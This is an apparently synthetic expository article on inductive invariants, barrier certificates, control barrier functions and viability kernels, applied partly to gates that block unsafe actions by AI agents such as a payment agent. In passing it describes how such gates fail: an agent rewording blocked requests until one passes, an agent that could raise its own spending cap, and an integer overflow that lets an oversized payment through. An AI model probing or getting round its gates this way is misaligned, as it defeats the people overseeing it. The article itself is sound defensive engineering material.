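# Inductive invariants and barrier certificates: guaranteeing safety over an unlimited sequence of actions

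## How can checking one step guarantee every later step?

An inductive invariant is a condition that is true when a system starts and that no permitted step can make false. Checking both points proves that the condition will still be true after ten steps or ten billion, even though the check covers only one step at a time. Computer scientists use inductive invariants to prove that programs, chips and operating-system kernels never enter certain bad states. Control engineers use a function called a barrier certificate for the same purpose in systems that move continuously. In 2026 several research groups applied this reasoning to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending a payment or changing a booking. Such an agent may take many thousands of actions with nobody watching, and a clean record over the first hundred is weak evidence about the rest.

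### A payment agent as a transition system

An agent pays a small firm's invoices and must never pay out more than 1,000 dollars in total. The state of a system is everything about it that affects what can happen next. For this agent, the state is a single number s, the total it has paid so far. Paying an amount a greater than zero changes the state from s to s + a, while an action such as opening an invoice leaves s unchanged. A transition system consists of a set of states, the starting states (here only s = 0), and a rule that determines which states can follow each state under each action.

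A gate between the agent and the bank allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. This gate allows a payment only if s + a ≤ 1,000. Because a blocked payment never reaches the bank, the gate is part of the rule, and a payment that would take s above 1,000 is not a permitted step.

"Never pay out more than 1,000 dollars" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define safety formally. If a run of the system violates a safety property, the bad thing has happened by an identifiable point in the run, and nothing afterwards can undo it. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, call the finite part of the run up to such a point a bad prefix. Since every violation happens at some numbered step, a proof that covers step n for every n rules out any violation.

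### The induction

Let I be some condition on states. For the payment agent, I is "s ≤ 1,000". Three things need checking:

1. Every starting state satisfies I.
2. If a state satisfies I and a permitted step leads from it to another state, the other state satisfies I too.
3. No state that satisfies I is unsafe.

A condition that passes the first two tests is an inductive invariant, and passing the third makes it useful for proving the safety property. Howell and Kapritsos (2022) teach the three tests together in *Formal Verification of Systems Software*, a course at the University of Michigan. In the payment agent example, I passes all three. The agent starts with s = 0, which is at most 1,000. Opening an invoice does not change s, and a payment goes through only if s + a ≤ 1,000, so the new state also satisfies I. I passes the third test because "unsafe" here means s > 1,000.

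Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states that any run of the system passes through. By the first test, s₀ satisfies I. If sₙ satisfies I, then by the second test sₙ₊₁ does too, because the step between them is permitted. By induction, every state in the run satisfies I, however long the run is, and by the third test none of them is unsafe.

The argument does not depend on how the agent picks its actions. It applies equally to a stupid agent and a malicious one, provided that all their payments go through the gate, so it appeals to people who cannot predict what a language model will do. *ToolGate* (2026), which describes a system that attaches a formal contract to each software tool a language model may call, sketches the same proof. If every contract is sound and an invariant holds at the start, then the invariant holds after every reachable sequence of tool calls, by induction on the number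 of calls. The theorem assumes that each contract correctly describes what its tool does, which is harder to establish than the induction.

When a system has few states, a computer can check an invariant without induction by testing it in every reachable state. Baier and Katoen show that the work this takes grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports such a check on a model of an agent's rules for actions, budgets and obligations. The model has 273 reachable states, and five invariants hold in all of them, including that the agent stays within its budget. To test the checker, the researchers introduced five faults into the model, and the checker caught each one and produced the shortest path to it.

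But 273 is a very small number of states. The payment agent has 100,001 reachable states if it pays in whole cents. With twelve accounts, each with its own cap, it would have about 10⁶⁰, too many for any computer to visit. The inductive proof for twelve accounts just repeats the one-account proof for each account.

### Invariants that are true but not inductive

An invariant is a condition that is true in every state the system can reach. It is inductive if every permitted step from a state that satisfies it leads to a state that also satisfies it. This must hold even for states the system never reaches, so a condition can be an invariant without being inductive.

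Bradley's *Understanding IC3*, a paper about an algorithm that searches for invariants, gives an example in which two numbers start at x = 1 and y = 1, and at each step both become x + y. The system runs through (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4), (8, 8) and so on, so y is always at least 1. Yet the step test for "y ≥ 1" fails, because the test covers every state that satisfies the condition, including states the system never reaches. One such state is x = −5, y = 1, and one step later both numbers are −4, which violates the condition. Bradley calls a state of this kind a counterexample to induction.

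We can fix the proof by adding the condition "x ≥ 0". If x is at least 0 and y is at least 1, then x + y is at least 1, so after the step y is still at least 1 and x is above 0. The conjunction "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" is therefore inductive, and it implies the original condition. Logicians call this strengthening. The stronger claim is easier to prove because we can assume more before each step. Neither condition is inductive on its own. For example, x = 0, y = −5 satisfies "x ≥ 0", but one step leads to x = −5.

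In the companion example, each step increases x by 1 and y by x. The condition "x ≥ 0" is inductive on its own and can then be used to prove "y ≥ 1". Bradley, following the logicians Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, advises proving conditions one at a time like this wherever possible. When each step instead replaces both numbers with x + y, the plain form of the method doesn't allow this, and someone has to come up with the whole conjunction at once.

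When the step test fails, the state where it fails may be reachable, in which case the system has a real fault, or unreachable, in which case the system may be safe and only the condition is too weak. Deciding which is most of the work in practice, and engineers have partly automated it for chips and kernels. In principle, every safe system has an inductive invariant that proves it safe. The set of reachable states is one, since the system starts inside that set and no step leads out of it. Howell and Kapritsos draw three nested regions, with the reachable states innermost, the inductive invariant around them, and the safe states around both. The difficulty is finding a middle region that has a short description. That region can include unreachable states. For example, "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" includes countless states that the system will never visit, such as (7, 3), and still proves the system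 safe.

### Why the risk does not add up

By contrast, if a gate has even a small error rate, the risk grows with the number of actions. Suppose a second language model reads each proposed action and lets a harmful one through with probability p = 0.0001 per action, independently each time. The chance that all N actions go well is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is about 9.5% for 1,000 actions, 63% for 10,000, and nearly 100% for 100,000. To keep the risk under 1% over 10,000 actions, the gate could err at most about once in a million actions.

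Assuming that errors are independent is convenient, but it can make the formula overestimate or underestimate the risk. If all the errors come from one blind spot, a long run of routine work may never encounter it, but an agent that rewords a blocked request until some version gets through will find it much sooner than the formula predicts.

With an inductive invariant, no such probability p compounds over the steps. The second test covers every permitted step from every state that satisfies the condition, so the ten-thousandth action, like the first, starts from a state that satisfies it. This guarantee requires the test to hold without exception. If each step preserves the condition only with probability 0.9999, the chance of a violation within 10,000 steps is about 63%, the same as for the fallible gate.

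The premises may still be wrong. Somebody may have described the bank's software incorrectly or made a mistake in programming the gate. If an auditor puts the chance of some such flaw at q, then the chance of a violation is at most q, whether the agent takes ten actions or ten million, because a violation can't happen without a flaw. The method does not make q small, and an honest auditor might well put it above 0.0001. The bound also assumes that premises that are true at the outset stay true. If the bank changes its payment software every month, each change brings a new chance of a flaw, so the risk grows with time.

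### The spending cap needs a memory

Many firms would give the payment agent a different rule, a limit of 100 dollars per transfer. Payments that each respect this limit can still add up to any total; eleven payments of 100 dollars make 1,100. The step test fails at s = 950, where the rule permits a payment of 100 that brings the total to 1,050. This time the counterexample is reachable, by nine payments of 100 and one of 50, so the system is unsafe and no strengthening of the invariant will help. A gate that checks only the proposed transfer can't prevent this, because whether a payment is safe also depends on how much has already been spent. If the gate also keeps a running total, it can block any payment that would exceed the overall limit, and the proof works as before.

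*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by AI agents, has both kinds of limit. Its policy engine checks each request against a maximum per transaction and against limits on rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. These totals include outstanding reservations, which matters when money leaves the account some time after the gate approves a payment. Suppose the gate compares s + a with 1,000, where s counts only the money that has already left. If s is 900, two requests for 100 dollars in quick succession both pass, and the total ends at 1,100.

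The remedy is to include the approved but unsettled amount, r, in the state and to test whether s + r + a ≤ 1,000. As with x and y, the condition "s ≤ 1,000" is then true in every reachable state but is not inductive, because the unreachable state s = 950, r = 100 satisfies it and a settlement from there leads to s = 1,050. The condition "s + r ≤ 1,000 and r ≥ 0" is inductive. Approvals preserve it because they have to pass the test, and settlements preserve it because they only move money from r to s, which leaves the sum unchanged.

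If anyone can change the cap, it is also part of the state. An agent that could raise its own cap could stay within it forever, so proving that it stays within the cap would not guarantee safety. *AESP* requires human authorization for any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

Other safety properties also depend on what happened earlier. Baier and Katoen give the examples of a cash machine that may pay out only after the customer has entered the right PIN, and a vending machine that must never have dispensed more drinks than it has received coins. A snapshot of the vending machine as it dispenses a drink is not enough to check its requirement. Adding one bit for "PIN accepted", or a count of coins minus drinks, turns each requirement into a condition on the present state, so the induction applies again.

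The same need arises with language-model agents. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a policy language for them, gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A plain list of allowed tools would have to include the tool for sending money, which would let the agent send any amount to anyone. A policy that records what the agent has looked up can restrict the payment to a sender and an amount that appear in the past week's transactions.

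### Safe and idle

An agent that never pays anything keeps s at 0 and so satisfies the invariant. It also satisfies most other invariants, as long as nothing else changes the starting state. Baier and Katoen remark that an algorithm can meet a safety property by doing nothing, and Alpern and Schneider derive from the definition that a safety property can never require something to happen. Requirements that something good eventually happens, such as the agent paying every valid invoice, are liveness properties. They need another kind of proof, typically one that finds a quantity that shrinks with each step and cannot shrink forever. Alpern and Schneider prove that any requirement on the runs of a program combines a safety property and a liveness property, so proving an invariant addresses only the safety part.

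*NOMOS* (2026) describes a tool that turns written policies into gates for agents, and reports a trial with an airline reservation agent under ten policy rules. Without the gate, the agent made 413 calls that changed something, and 359 of them (87%) broke the policy. With the gate, it made only 28 such calls in 250 runs, and the gate refused 250 attempts. A separate, hand-written checker found that two of the 28 calls broke the policy. The violation rate fell about twelvefold, to 7%, although with so few calls the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 23%. Most of the fall in the number of violations came with the drop in calls, and a gate that refused every call would have reduced that number to zero.

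### Origins, and what a proof is relative to

The idea has at least two separate origins. In mathematics, it goes back to the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo. *Safety Verification for Impulsive Systems*, by Feketa, Bogomolov and Meurer, traces the study of safety in dynamical systems to his work of 1942. Nagumo found the exact conditions under which a system that follows a differential equation never leaves a given region. In the usual case, it is enough to check that the motion at the region's edge does not point outward. This is the step test applied to an infinitely short step. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), other mathematicians rediscovered the result more than once.

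Alan Turing suggested in 1949 that a programmer could check a long routine by attaching assertions to it and checking them one at a time. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned the suggestion into a general method. He attached a proposition to every connection in a program's flowchart, checked each command separately, and concluded by "induction on the number of commands executed" that each proposition holds whenever the program reaches it. He credited the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, restated the method as logical rules for program text. His rule for loops applies the same induction to repeated passes through a loop, so if one pass preserves a condition, any number of passes preserves it.

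Hoare also noted that such a proof holds provided that the machine conforms to the axioms the proof used, and he illustrated this with arithmetic. Computers hold only finitely many integers, and when a sum is too large, a machine may stop, return the largest integer it can hold, or start again from zero. Suppose that the payment gate stores whole dollars in 16 bits and starts again from zero at 65,536. When s is 900, the agent asks to pay 65,000. The true sum is 65,900, but the gate computes 364 and allows the payment. The induction given earlier is correct for ordinary integers, but it does not apply to this gate's arithmetic.

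A proof of an invariant always depends in this way on a model, the mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings respond to actions. Recent work on agents often states this dependence explicitly. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proves that an agent which sets its own subgoals never causes a state that its original task forbids, and describes the theorem as conditional. The theorem rests on eight assumptions, some of which concern whether the model is accurate and the checker is sound. The proof does not establish that any actual program meets these assumptions, so the paper offers separate evidence from tests of a finite reference version.

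The proof is also relative to a specification, the formal statement of what counts as unsafe. For the payment agent, the only unsafe condition specified is s > 1,000. If the agent pays a forged invoice for 900 dollars, s is 900 and the invariant still holds.

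## How do barrier certificates and control barrier functions do this for continuous motion?

A moving car has no next state, because between any two moments of its journey there is another. A test that goes from one state to the next therefore doesn't apply. Engineers describe such motion with a differential equation, x' = f(x), where x is the state, x' is its rate of change, and f gives the direction and speed of the motion at every state.

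For continuous motion, Nagumo's condition replaces the step test. It requires that the motion at a set's edge not point outward. A set that meets this condition is forward-invariant, so a system that starts inside never leaves. Interior points need no test because a continuous path must reach the edge before it can leave the set.

To turn this into algebra, engineers describe the set by a function h that is positive inside, 0 on the edge and negative outside. As the system moves, h changes at the rate h' = ∇h(x)·f(x). The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and the dot multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the products. Nagumo's condition becomes "h' ≥ 0 wherever h = 0". *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a direct proof of safety would have to reason about every possible trajectory,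 whereas a function of this kind can be checked one point at a time.

### Three conditions on a function B

In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, gave conditions under which a function B of the state proves a system safe:

1. B ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. B' ≤ 0 at every state where B = 0.

These conditions correspond to the three tests for programs, with "B ≤ 0" as the inductive invariant. Along any trajectory, B starts at or below 0 and changes continuously, so it has to pass through 0 before it can become positive. Condition 3 is meant to stop it there, and since B is positive in every unsafe state, the trajectory never reaches one. This argument doesn't require solving the differential equation, which is useful because few nonlinear differential equations have solutions that can be written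 down explicitly.

*Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) shows a gap in this argument with an example. A point on a line moves left at constant speed, x' = −1, and we want it to stay at x ≥ 0. Take B = −x³, with x = 1 as the start and x = −1 as the unsafe state. B is −1 at the start and 1 at the unsafe state. Its rate of change is 3x², which is 0 at x = 0, the only place where B = 0. All three conditions hold, but the point still reaches the unsafe state after two seconds.

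Having B' = 0 at a single instant doesn't keep B at 0. If t is the time since the crossing, then B = t³, which has a rate of change of 0 at t = 0 but is positive immediately afterwards. The test misses the crossing because the gradient of −x³ is zero at the edge, so B' is 0 there whichever way the point moves. If we describe the same set by B = −x, then B' = 1 at the edge and the test correctly fails. A test on the edge alone is therefore sound only if the gradient is nonzero everywhere on the edge and only one trajectory leads on from each state. The 2004 theorem doesn't require a nonzero gradient, so the example refutes it as stated.

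One fix is to require B' ≤ 0 at every state instead of only at the edge. B then never rises, so the proof needs no assumption about the gradient. The function −x³ fails this stricter test, since 3x² is positive everywhere except at 0. Prajna and Jadbabaie offer this version too, mainly because any weighted average of two functions that pass the strict test also passes, and efficient computer search methods depend on that property. But the strict test rules out a lot of harmless behavior. For example, B rises when a car drifts from the center of its lane toward the line, so the car fails the test even if it always turns back in time.

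A compromise is the condition B' ≤ γB, where γ is a constant. Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, credit it to Kong and coworkers and generalize it. With γ = −0.5, B may rise at a rate of up to 2 where B = −4 and up to 0.5 where B = −1, but it may not rise where B = 0. If B starts at or below 0, it stays there, because the product B·e^(−γt) changes at the rate (B' − γB)·e^(−γt), which is never positive, and B has the same sign as the product. The condition has to hold both inside and outside the safe set, and again the gradient does not matter.

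### A damped spring

A weight on a spring with friction has displacement x₁ and velocity x₂, which in suitable units obey x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ − x₂. Its state (x₁, x₂) starts within distance 1 of the rest state (0, 0), and states at distance 3 or more from the rest state are unsafe. The function B = x₁² + x₂² − 4 is 0 on the circle of radius 2 around the rest state.

At the start B is at most 1 − 4 = −3. In an unsafe state it is at least 9 − 4 = 5. Its rate of change is

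B' = 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂²,

which is never positive, so the weight never reaches radius 3, from any of the infinitely many starting states, however long it swings. A simulation would cover only the starts somebody tried and the time somebody waited. Because B never rises anywhere, the proof in fact gives more than we asked for: the weight never gets farther from (0, 0) than where it began.

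The theorem also allows for a disturbance d, an outside influence that can vary arbitrarily within a stated range. Condition 3 must hold for every value of d in that range. Suppose someone pushes the weight, so that x₂' = −x₁ − x₂ + d. The rate of change of B becomes 2x₂(d − x₂), which is positive whenever x₂ lies between 0 and d, so this B no longer proves safety, however gentle the push.

The spring is still safe, and a different function shows it. Let B = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − 4, which is 0 on a tilted ellipse. Its rate of change works out as −(x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²) + d(x₁ + 2x₂). On the ellipse the first bracket equals 4 and the second is never larger than 4 in size, so B' ≤ −4 + 4|d|. This is at most 0 for every push with |d| ≤ 1. The starting states have B ≤ −2.5 and the unsafe ones have B ≥ 0.5, so the other two conditions hold as well. The first certificate failed because on the circle of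 radius 2 there are points where B' is exactly 0, which leaves no room for anything the model omits. (Random disturbances without a bound need a different kind of guarantee.)

Many machines also make sudden jumps, as when a gearbox changes gear or a walking robot's foot hits the ground and its joint speeds change abruptly. Prajna and Jadbabaie give each mode of such a system its own function B and also require every jump from a state with B ≤ 0 to land in a state with B ≤ 0. This is the step test for programs, so one certificate can cover both the software that switches modes and the machine's motion between switches.

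### Does every safe system have a certificate?

Every safe system that moves in steps has an inductive invariant. A barrier certificate must also be a smooth function, so it isn't obvious that every safe system has one.

*On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) starts with a system of four states. State 1 is the start, state 4 is unsafe, and the permitted steps lead from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. A certificate would assign a number Bᵢ to each state i so that the number never rises along a step, yet is higher at 4 than at 1. No such certificate exists here, because the steps 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, which form a path to the unsafe state, require B₄ ≤ B₂ ≤ B₁. If we reverse the step between 2 and 4, B₄ has no upper limit and a certificate exists. For any finite system, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees either a certificate or a path from the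 start to an unsafe state.

Their main theorem extends this to continuous motion. Under three assumptions, a certificate exists if and only if the system is safe. The function f must be continuously differentiable. The region under study, the set of starting states and the unsafe set must each be closed and bounded. Finally, some smooth function must strictly decrease along the motion everywhere in the region.

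The last assumption is the restrictive one. It excludes any motion that returns to where it was and any region that contains an equilibrium, because no function can fall where nothing moves. It holds if every trajectory leaves the neighborhood of the region within some fixed time, as when an aircraft crosses a sector of airspace. But many systems that engineers want to certify are supposed to come to rest. For these, Prajna and Rantzer suggest dropping condition 3 in a small area around the equilibrium. This works if the system can never leave that area (or never enter it) and the area contains no starting or unsafe states. The spring doesn't meet this requirement either, because its starting states surround the rest point. It still has a certificate, so the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

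The theorem does not show how to find B. Searching for B by computer is a large subject. Dai and colleagues point out that failing to find a polynomial certificate does not show that a system is unsafe.

### From proving to enforcing

A barrier certificate applies to a system that already has its controller. Often, though, nobody can guarantee that the controller is safe, as with a human driver or a neural network, and the aim is to correct its commands as it issues them. The motion then depends on a command u as well as the state, x' = f(x, u), and for each state the engineer needs to know which commands keep h at or above 0.

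Let h be a robot's distance from a wall in meters. Requiring h' ≥ 0 at all times, as some early definitions in effect did, would prevent the robot from ever moving closer to the wall. Requiring h' ≥ 0 only where h = 0 would let the robot drive at full speed until it touched the wall, where it would have to stop instantly. Konda and colleagues warn that a constraint that applies only on the edge can make the controller's output jump and leave it sensitive to sensor noise and model errors.

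Control barrier functions, in the form Ames and colleagues present, impose a limit that tightens as the margin shrinks:

h' ≥ −αh, with α a positive constant.

The robot may approach quickly while far away but must slow down as it gets near. This is the condition B' ≤ γB again, with h = −B and α = −γ. The same one-line proof gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so h never reaches 0 if it starts positive.

In the general definition, α may be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and h is a control barrier function if at every state some available command achieves h' ≥ −α(h). Allowing any such α brings back the problem of gradients that vanish on the edge. For x' = −1 and h = x³, the function α(h) = 3h^(2/3) satisfies the inequality throughout the safe set, yet the point still leaves the set. The theorems therefore require either that the gradient of h be nonzero on the edge or that the inequality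 also hold in a zone outside the set.

The condition limits the motion even deep inside the safe set, but it is no stricter than necessary when the set is closed and bounded and the gradient of h does not vanish on its edge. Ames and colleagues report that if some controller can keep the system inside such a set, then h satisfies the condition for some choice of α. The condition also helps the system recover if noise or a modeling error pushes it slightly outside the set. There h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and every permitted command makes h rise.

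### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter is a gate for a physical controller that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest permitted one. Given the controller's command u₀, it solves this problem many times a second:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

For most vehicles and robots, the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so the constraint is linear in u. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, which a small processor can solve in real time.

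Suppose a cart moves along a track at whatever velocity we command, x' = u, and must not pass x = 10 meters. Take h = 10 − x and α = 0.5. Then h' = −u, and the condition −u ≥ −0.5(10 − x) simplifies to u ≤ 0.5(10 − x). At x = 2 the maximum velocity is 4 meters per second, so a command of 3 passes unchanged. At x = 8 the maximum is 1, so the filter cuts the command from 3 to 1. If the controller keeps commanding 3, the filter starts to intervene at x = 4, and from there the cart's distance from the 10-meter mark shrinks by 39% every second without ever reaching 0. If the cart somehow got to x = 12, the filter would make it move back at 1 meter per second or more. With α = 2, the filter would not intervene before x = 8.5, and the cart would approach the 10-meter mark faster.

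A simpler filter leaves every command unchanged until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then switches to a fallback action. Wang and colleagues note that this restricts the controller least in principle, but that if the controller keeps pushing toward the edge, the filter switches rapidly back and forth and the machine moves erratically.

A filter that makes the smallest change at each moment doesn't always make the smallest change overall. In a simulation from *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023), two cars approached an intersection under a conventional control barrier function. The filter kept them safe by braking both to a permanent stop, so neither got across. With a barrier function based on the cars' predicted positions, one car slowed down, the other sped up, and both crossed. In a second simulation, a satellite had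 to avoid a piece of debris, and the conventional filter reacted so late that it needed more than ten times as much thrust as the predictive one. The predictive filter took 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1 for the conventional filter and 400 for a planner that optimized the whole path. However, the predictive filter's proof relies on smoothness assumptions that the researchers describe as hard to meet in general.

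### Commands that act late

Few carts can change velocity instantly, so a more realistic model has a position x and a speed v, and the command u is the acceleration. With h = 10 − x we get h' = −v, which does not contain u. The command therefore can't affect whether the inequality holds, and the filter has nothing to adjust. Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control for Autonomous Systems*, describe this as a confusion of two sets. Distance from an obstacle defines the states that are acceptable now, whereas a control barrier function has to define the states from which the controller can remain safe.

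The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the command appears, which is 2 for this cart. The usual remedy is to impose the condition in stages. Define ψ = h' + h, which here is 10 − x − v. As long as ψ ≥ 0, we have h' ≥ −h, so h stays at or above 0. The command appears in ψ' = −v − u, so the filter can enforce ψ' ≥ −ψ, which simplifies to u ≤ 10 − x − 2v. At x = 8 and v = 1, the cart may coast but not accelerate. At x = 8 and v = 2, it must brake at 2 meters per second squared or more. The guarantee covers only carts that start with ψ ≥ 0, so it excludes a cart at x = 8 and v = 3, even though that cart has not yet passed the limit.

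Ames and colleagues show the method on a model of a two-legged robot that walks across stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimeters means a fall. The foot has to be on the stone only at the moment it lands, but they turn this requirement into a condition on the whole swing of the leg. The foot must stay inside one circle and outside another, and the circles are placed so that the only way down between them ends on the stone. In their cruise control example, they avoid the problem by including speed in h, so that braking affects h' directly. They use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and τ is the minimum gap in seconds.

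### Limits on the command

So far we have assumed that the cart can brake as hard as the filter requires. At x = 5 and v = 5, the staged condition requires u ≤ −5. If the brakes can slow the cart by only 1 meter per second squared, no available command satisfies the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution. The cart physically cannot stop in time, because it needs 12.5 meters to stop from 5 meters per second and has only 5 meters.

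The program can become infeasible in the middle of a run. This happened with a conventional filter when Garg and colleagues simulated a car following a leader that brakes for ten seconds. They kept the program solvable by adjusting a parameter of the barrier condition as the commands approached their limits, then returning it to its normal value.

A more thorough remedy is to protect a smaller set, chosen to account for the limits on commands. For a cart moving toward the position limit x = 10 with maximum braking a, let h = 10 − x − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Full braking keeps h constant, so a permitted command always exists. With a = 1, the speed limit is about 3.2 meters per second at x = 5 and 2 at x = 8. Garg and colleagues derive a general formula that reduces to this one when the available braking is constant and also allows for bounded disturbances.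 When no formula is available, engineers can build h from a simulated emergency maneuver, known as a backup controller.

### Between one check and the next

The proofs above assume that the filter corrects the command at every instant, but a digital controller computes a command and holds it for a fixed period. For example, the simple cart with x' = u may move at 1 meter per second when x = 8. If the controller holds that command for three seconds, the cart ends up at x = 11. The command was within the speed limit when the controller checked it, but a second later the limit had fallen below 1 meter per second. With α = 0.5, the cart stays safe only if the period is at most two seconds.

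The continuous condition guarantees h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt). Wang and colleagues give the matching condition for sampled control, which requires the predicted value of h at the next check, T seconds later, to be at least h·e^(−αT). With three seconds between checks, this limits the cart at x = 8 to about 0.52 meters per second, and at that speed it reaches x ≈ 9.55 by the next check.

Even so, a system can be safe at every check and unsafe in between. In the debris simulation, the two objects would have been dangerously close for only 0.14 seconds, so a filter that checked once a second could easily have missed it. The remedy is to prove that the system stays in the set for the whole time each command is held, including the end. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) shows how to do this while allowing for errors in the measured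 state. The paper also extends the method to systems in which commands take effect after a delay, and tests it in a simulation of a Segway.

### Separate actions

Some systems act only at separate moments, and for these the condition becomes simpler. A discrete-time control barrier function is a function h for which, at every safe state, some available action leads to a next state with

h(next state) ≥ β(h(present state)),

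where β is strictly increasing and β(0) = 0. If h is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 after the action, and induction covers the rest. There is no gradient to vanish and no derivative in which the command might fail to appear.

The payment agent fits this form with h = 1,000 − s, the money left under its cap. Choosing β(h) = 0.9h lets each payment use at most a tenth of what remains. The largest allowed payments are then 100 dollars, 90, 81 and so on, and the first ten add up to about 651 dollars. Replacing β by 0 gives the original gate, which requires only that h not become negative. Both rules keep the total from ever exceeding 1,000 dollars, but the 0.9h rule also limits the damage a single bad payment can do.

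Wang and colleagues caution that finding the nearest permitted command is generally harder in discrete time, because the constraint is no longer linear in the command. For payments, the calculation is a single subtraction, but deciding what "nearest" should mean is harder. A cart slowed from 3 meters per second to 1 still reaches its destination, while a payment cut from 300 dollars to 100 leaves the supplier's bill unsettled. Other actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, may have no smaller version, so the gate can only allow or block them.

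## Why can a state that looks safe already be beyond recovery?

A car is driving at 20 meters per second toward a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. If the wall is 30 meters away and there is no room to steer, the car has not hit anything yet, but even with full braking it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 meters per second. The driver's last chance to avoid the crash was half a second earlier, when the wall was 40 meters away.

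A gate that checks only whether the next state is a crash would let the car get this far, and by the time it blocked a command, every available command would lead into the wall. The gate therefore has to keep the car within a smaller set of states than those that are not crashes. Jean-Pierre Aubin, the mathematician who founded viability theory, called this set the viability kernel. It is the largest set of safe states from which some choice of actions avoids harm forever. States inside the kernel are recoverable. A car 30 meters from the wall at 20 meters per second is safe but not recoverable. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, define the kernel for systems with finitely many states and note that any state outside it leads to failure in finite time.

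For a car at distance d and speed v, the kernel consists of the states with d ≥ v²/10. The emergency-stop function h = 10 − x − v²/(2a) protected the same set for the cart. The kernel depends on which actions are available. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 meters to stop, or 80 on a wet road that halves the braking. If the lane beside it is empty, it might still avoid a collision by swerving from 30 meters away.

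### Computing the kernel by deletion

When a system has finitely many states, a short procedure finds the kernel. It starts with all the safe states and repeatedly deletes each state from which every action can lead outside the remaining set, until there are no more states to delete.

Take a canoe on a river that runs toward a weir. It can be at the dock, in the upper, middle or lower reach, or over the weir, which is the only unsafe state. At each step the canoeist either paddles upstream or drifts:

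| Present state | Paddle upstream | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | dock | upper reach |
| Upper reach | dock | middle reach |
| Middle reach | upper or lower reach, depending on the wind | lower reach |
| Lower reach | weir | weir |

The procedure starts with the dock and the three reaches. The first round deletes the lower reach, where both actions lead over the weir. The second round deletes the middle reach, because drifting leads to the lower reach and paddling may lead there too. The third round deletes nothing, because a canoeist in the upper reach can paddle to the dock and one at the dock can stay there. The kernel is the dock and the upper reach.

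A canoe in the middle reach may still get home if the wind is favorable. When the model includes influences that nobody controls, the system can sometimes stay safe from a state outside the kernel, but no choice of actions can guarantee it. If paddling from the middle reach always led to the upper reach, the middle reach would belong to the kernel.

The procedure must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one state. From each state that remains, some action is certain to lead to a state that also remains, so the system can stay in the set forever. From a state removed in round k, bad luck can cause harm within k steps, whatever actions the system takes. The procedure therefore keeps exactly the recoverable states. Like checking an invariant state by state, it works only when there are few enough states to list.

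### The least restrictive gate

The kernel also determines the best gate, which permits exactly those actions whose outcomes all lie in the kernel. For the canoe, this gate allows both actions at the dock and only paddling in the upper reach. Any action it blocks could lead to a state from which nobody can rule out harm, so every other gate that guarantees safety must block that action too. The gate always permits at least one action, because every state in the kernel has one whose outcomes all stay in the kernel. The kernel is an inductive invariant of the gated system, and it is the largest one that a gate can maintain while always permitting at least one action.

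In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied supervisors for systems such as factories and communication systems. A supervisor watches a sequence of events and can disable some of them, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as the machine breaking down. They showed that among all the sets of event sequences that a supervisor can enforce within a given specification, there is always a largest one, because if a supervisor can enforce each of two such sets, it can also enforce their union. Their theory can also require that the system always remains able to finish its task, which rules out a supervisor that keeps a factory safe by steering it into a dead end.

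Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) brought the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, they start from a formal safety specification and a simplified model that covers only the aspects of the environment that matter for safety. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and solve it to find the states from which the learner can stay safe. The resulting shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Since the shield works from the first trial, the guarantee covers the learner's early mistakes as well as its final behavior. It holds only if the simplified model is accurate. (Shields for language models often have to estimate a probability of harm instead.)

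### Certifying one fallback

Engineers can guarantee safety without finding the whole kernel by picking one fallback action or controller that they understand well and certifying only the states from which it works. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and coworkers developed in the 1990s, pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simple, verified baseline controller. The advanced controller runs the machine until its state nears the limit of what the baseline can handle, and then the baseline takes over.

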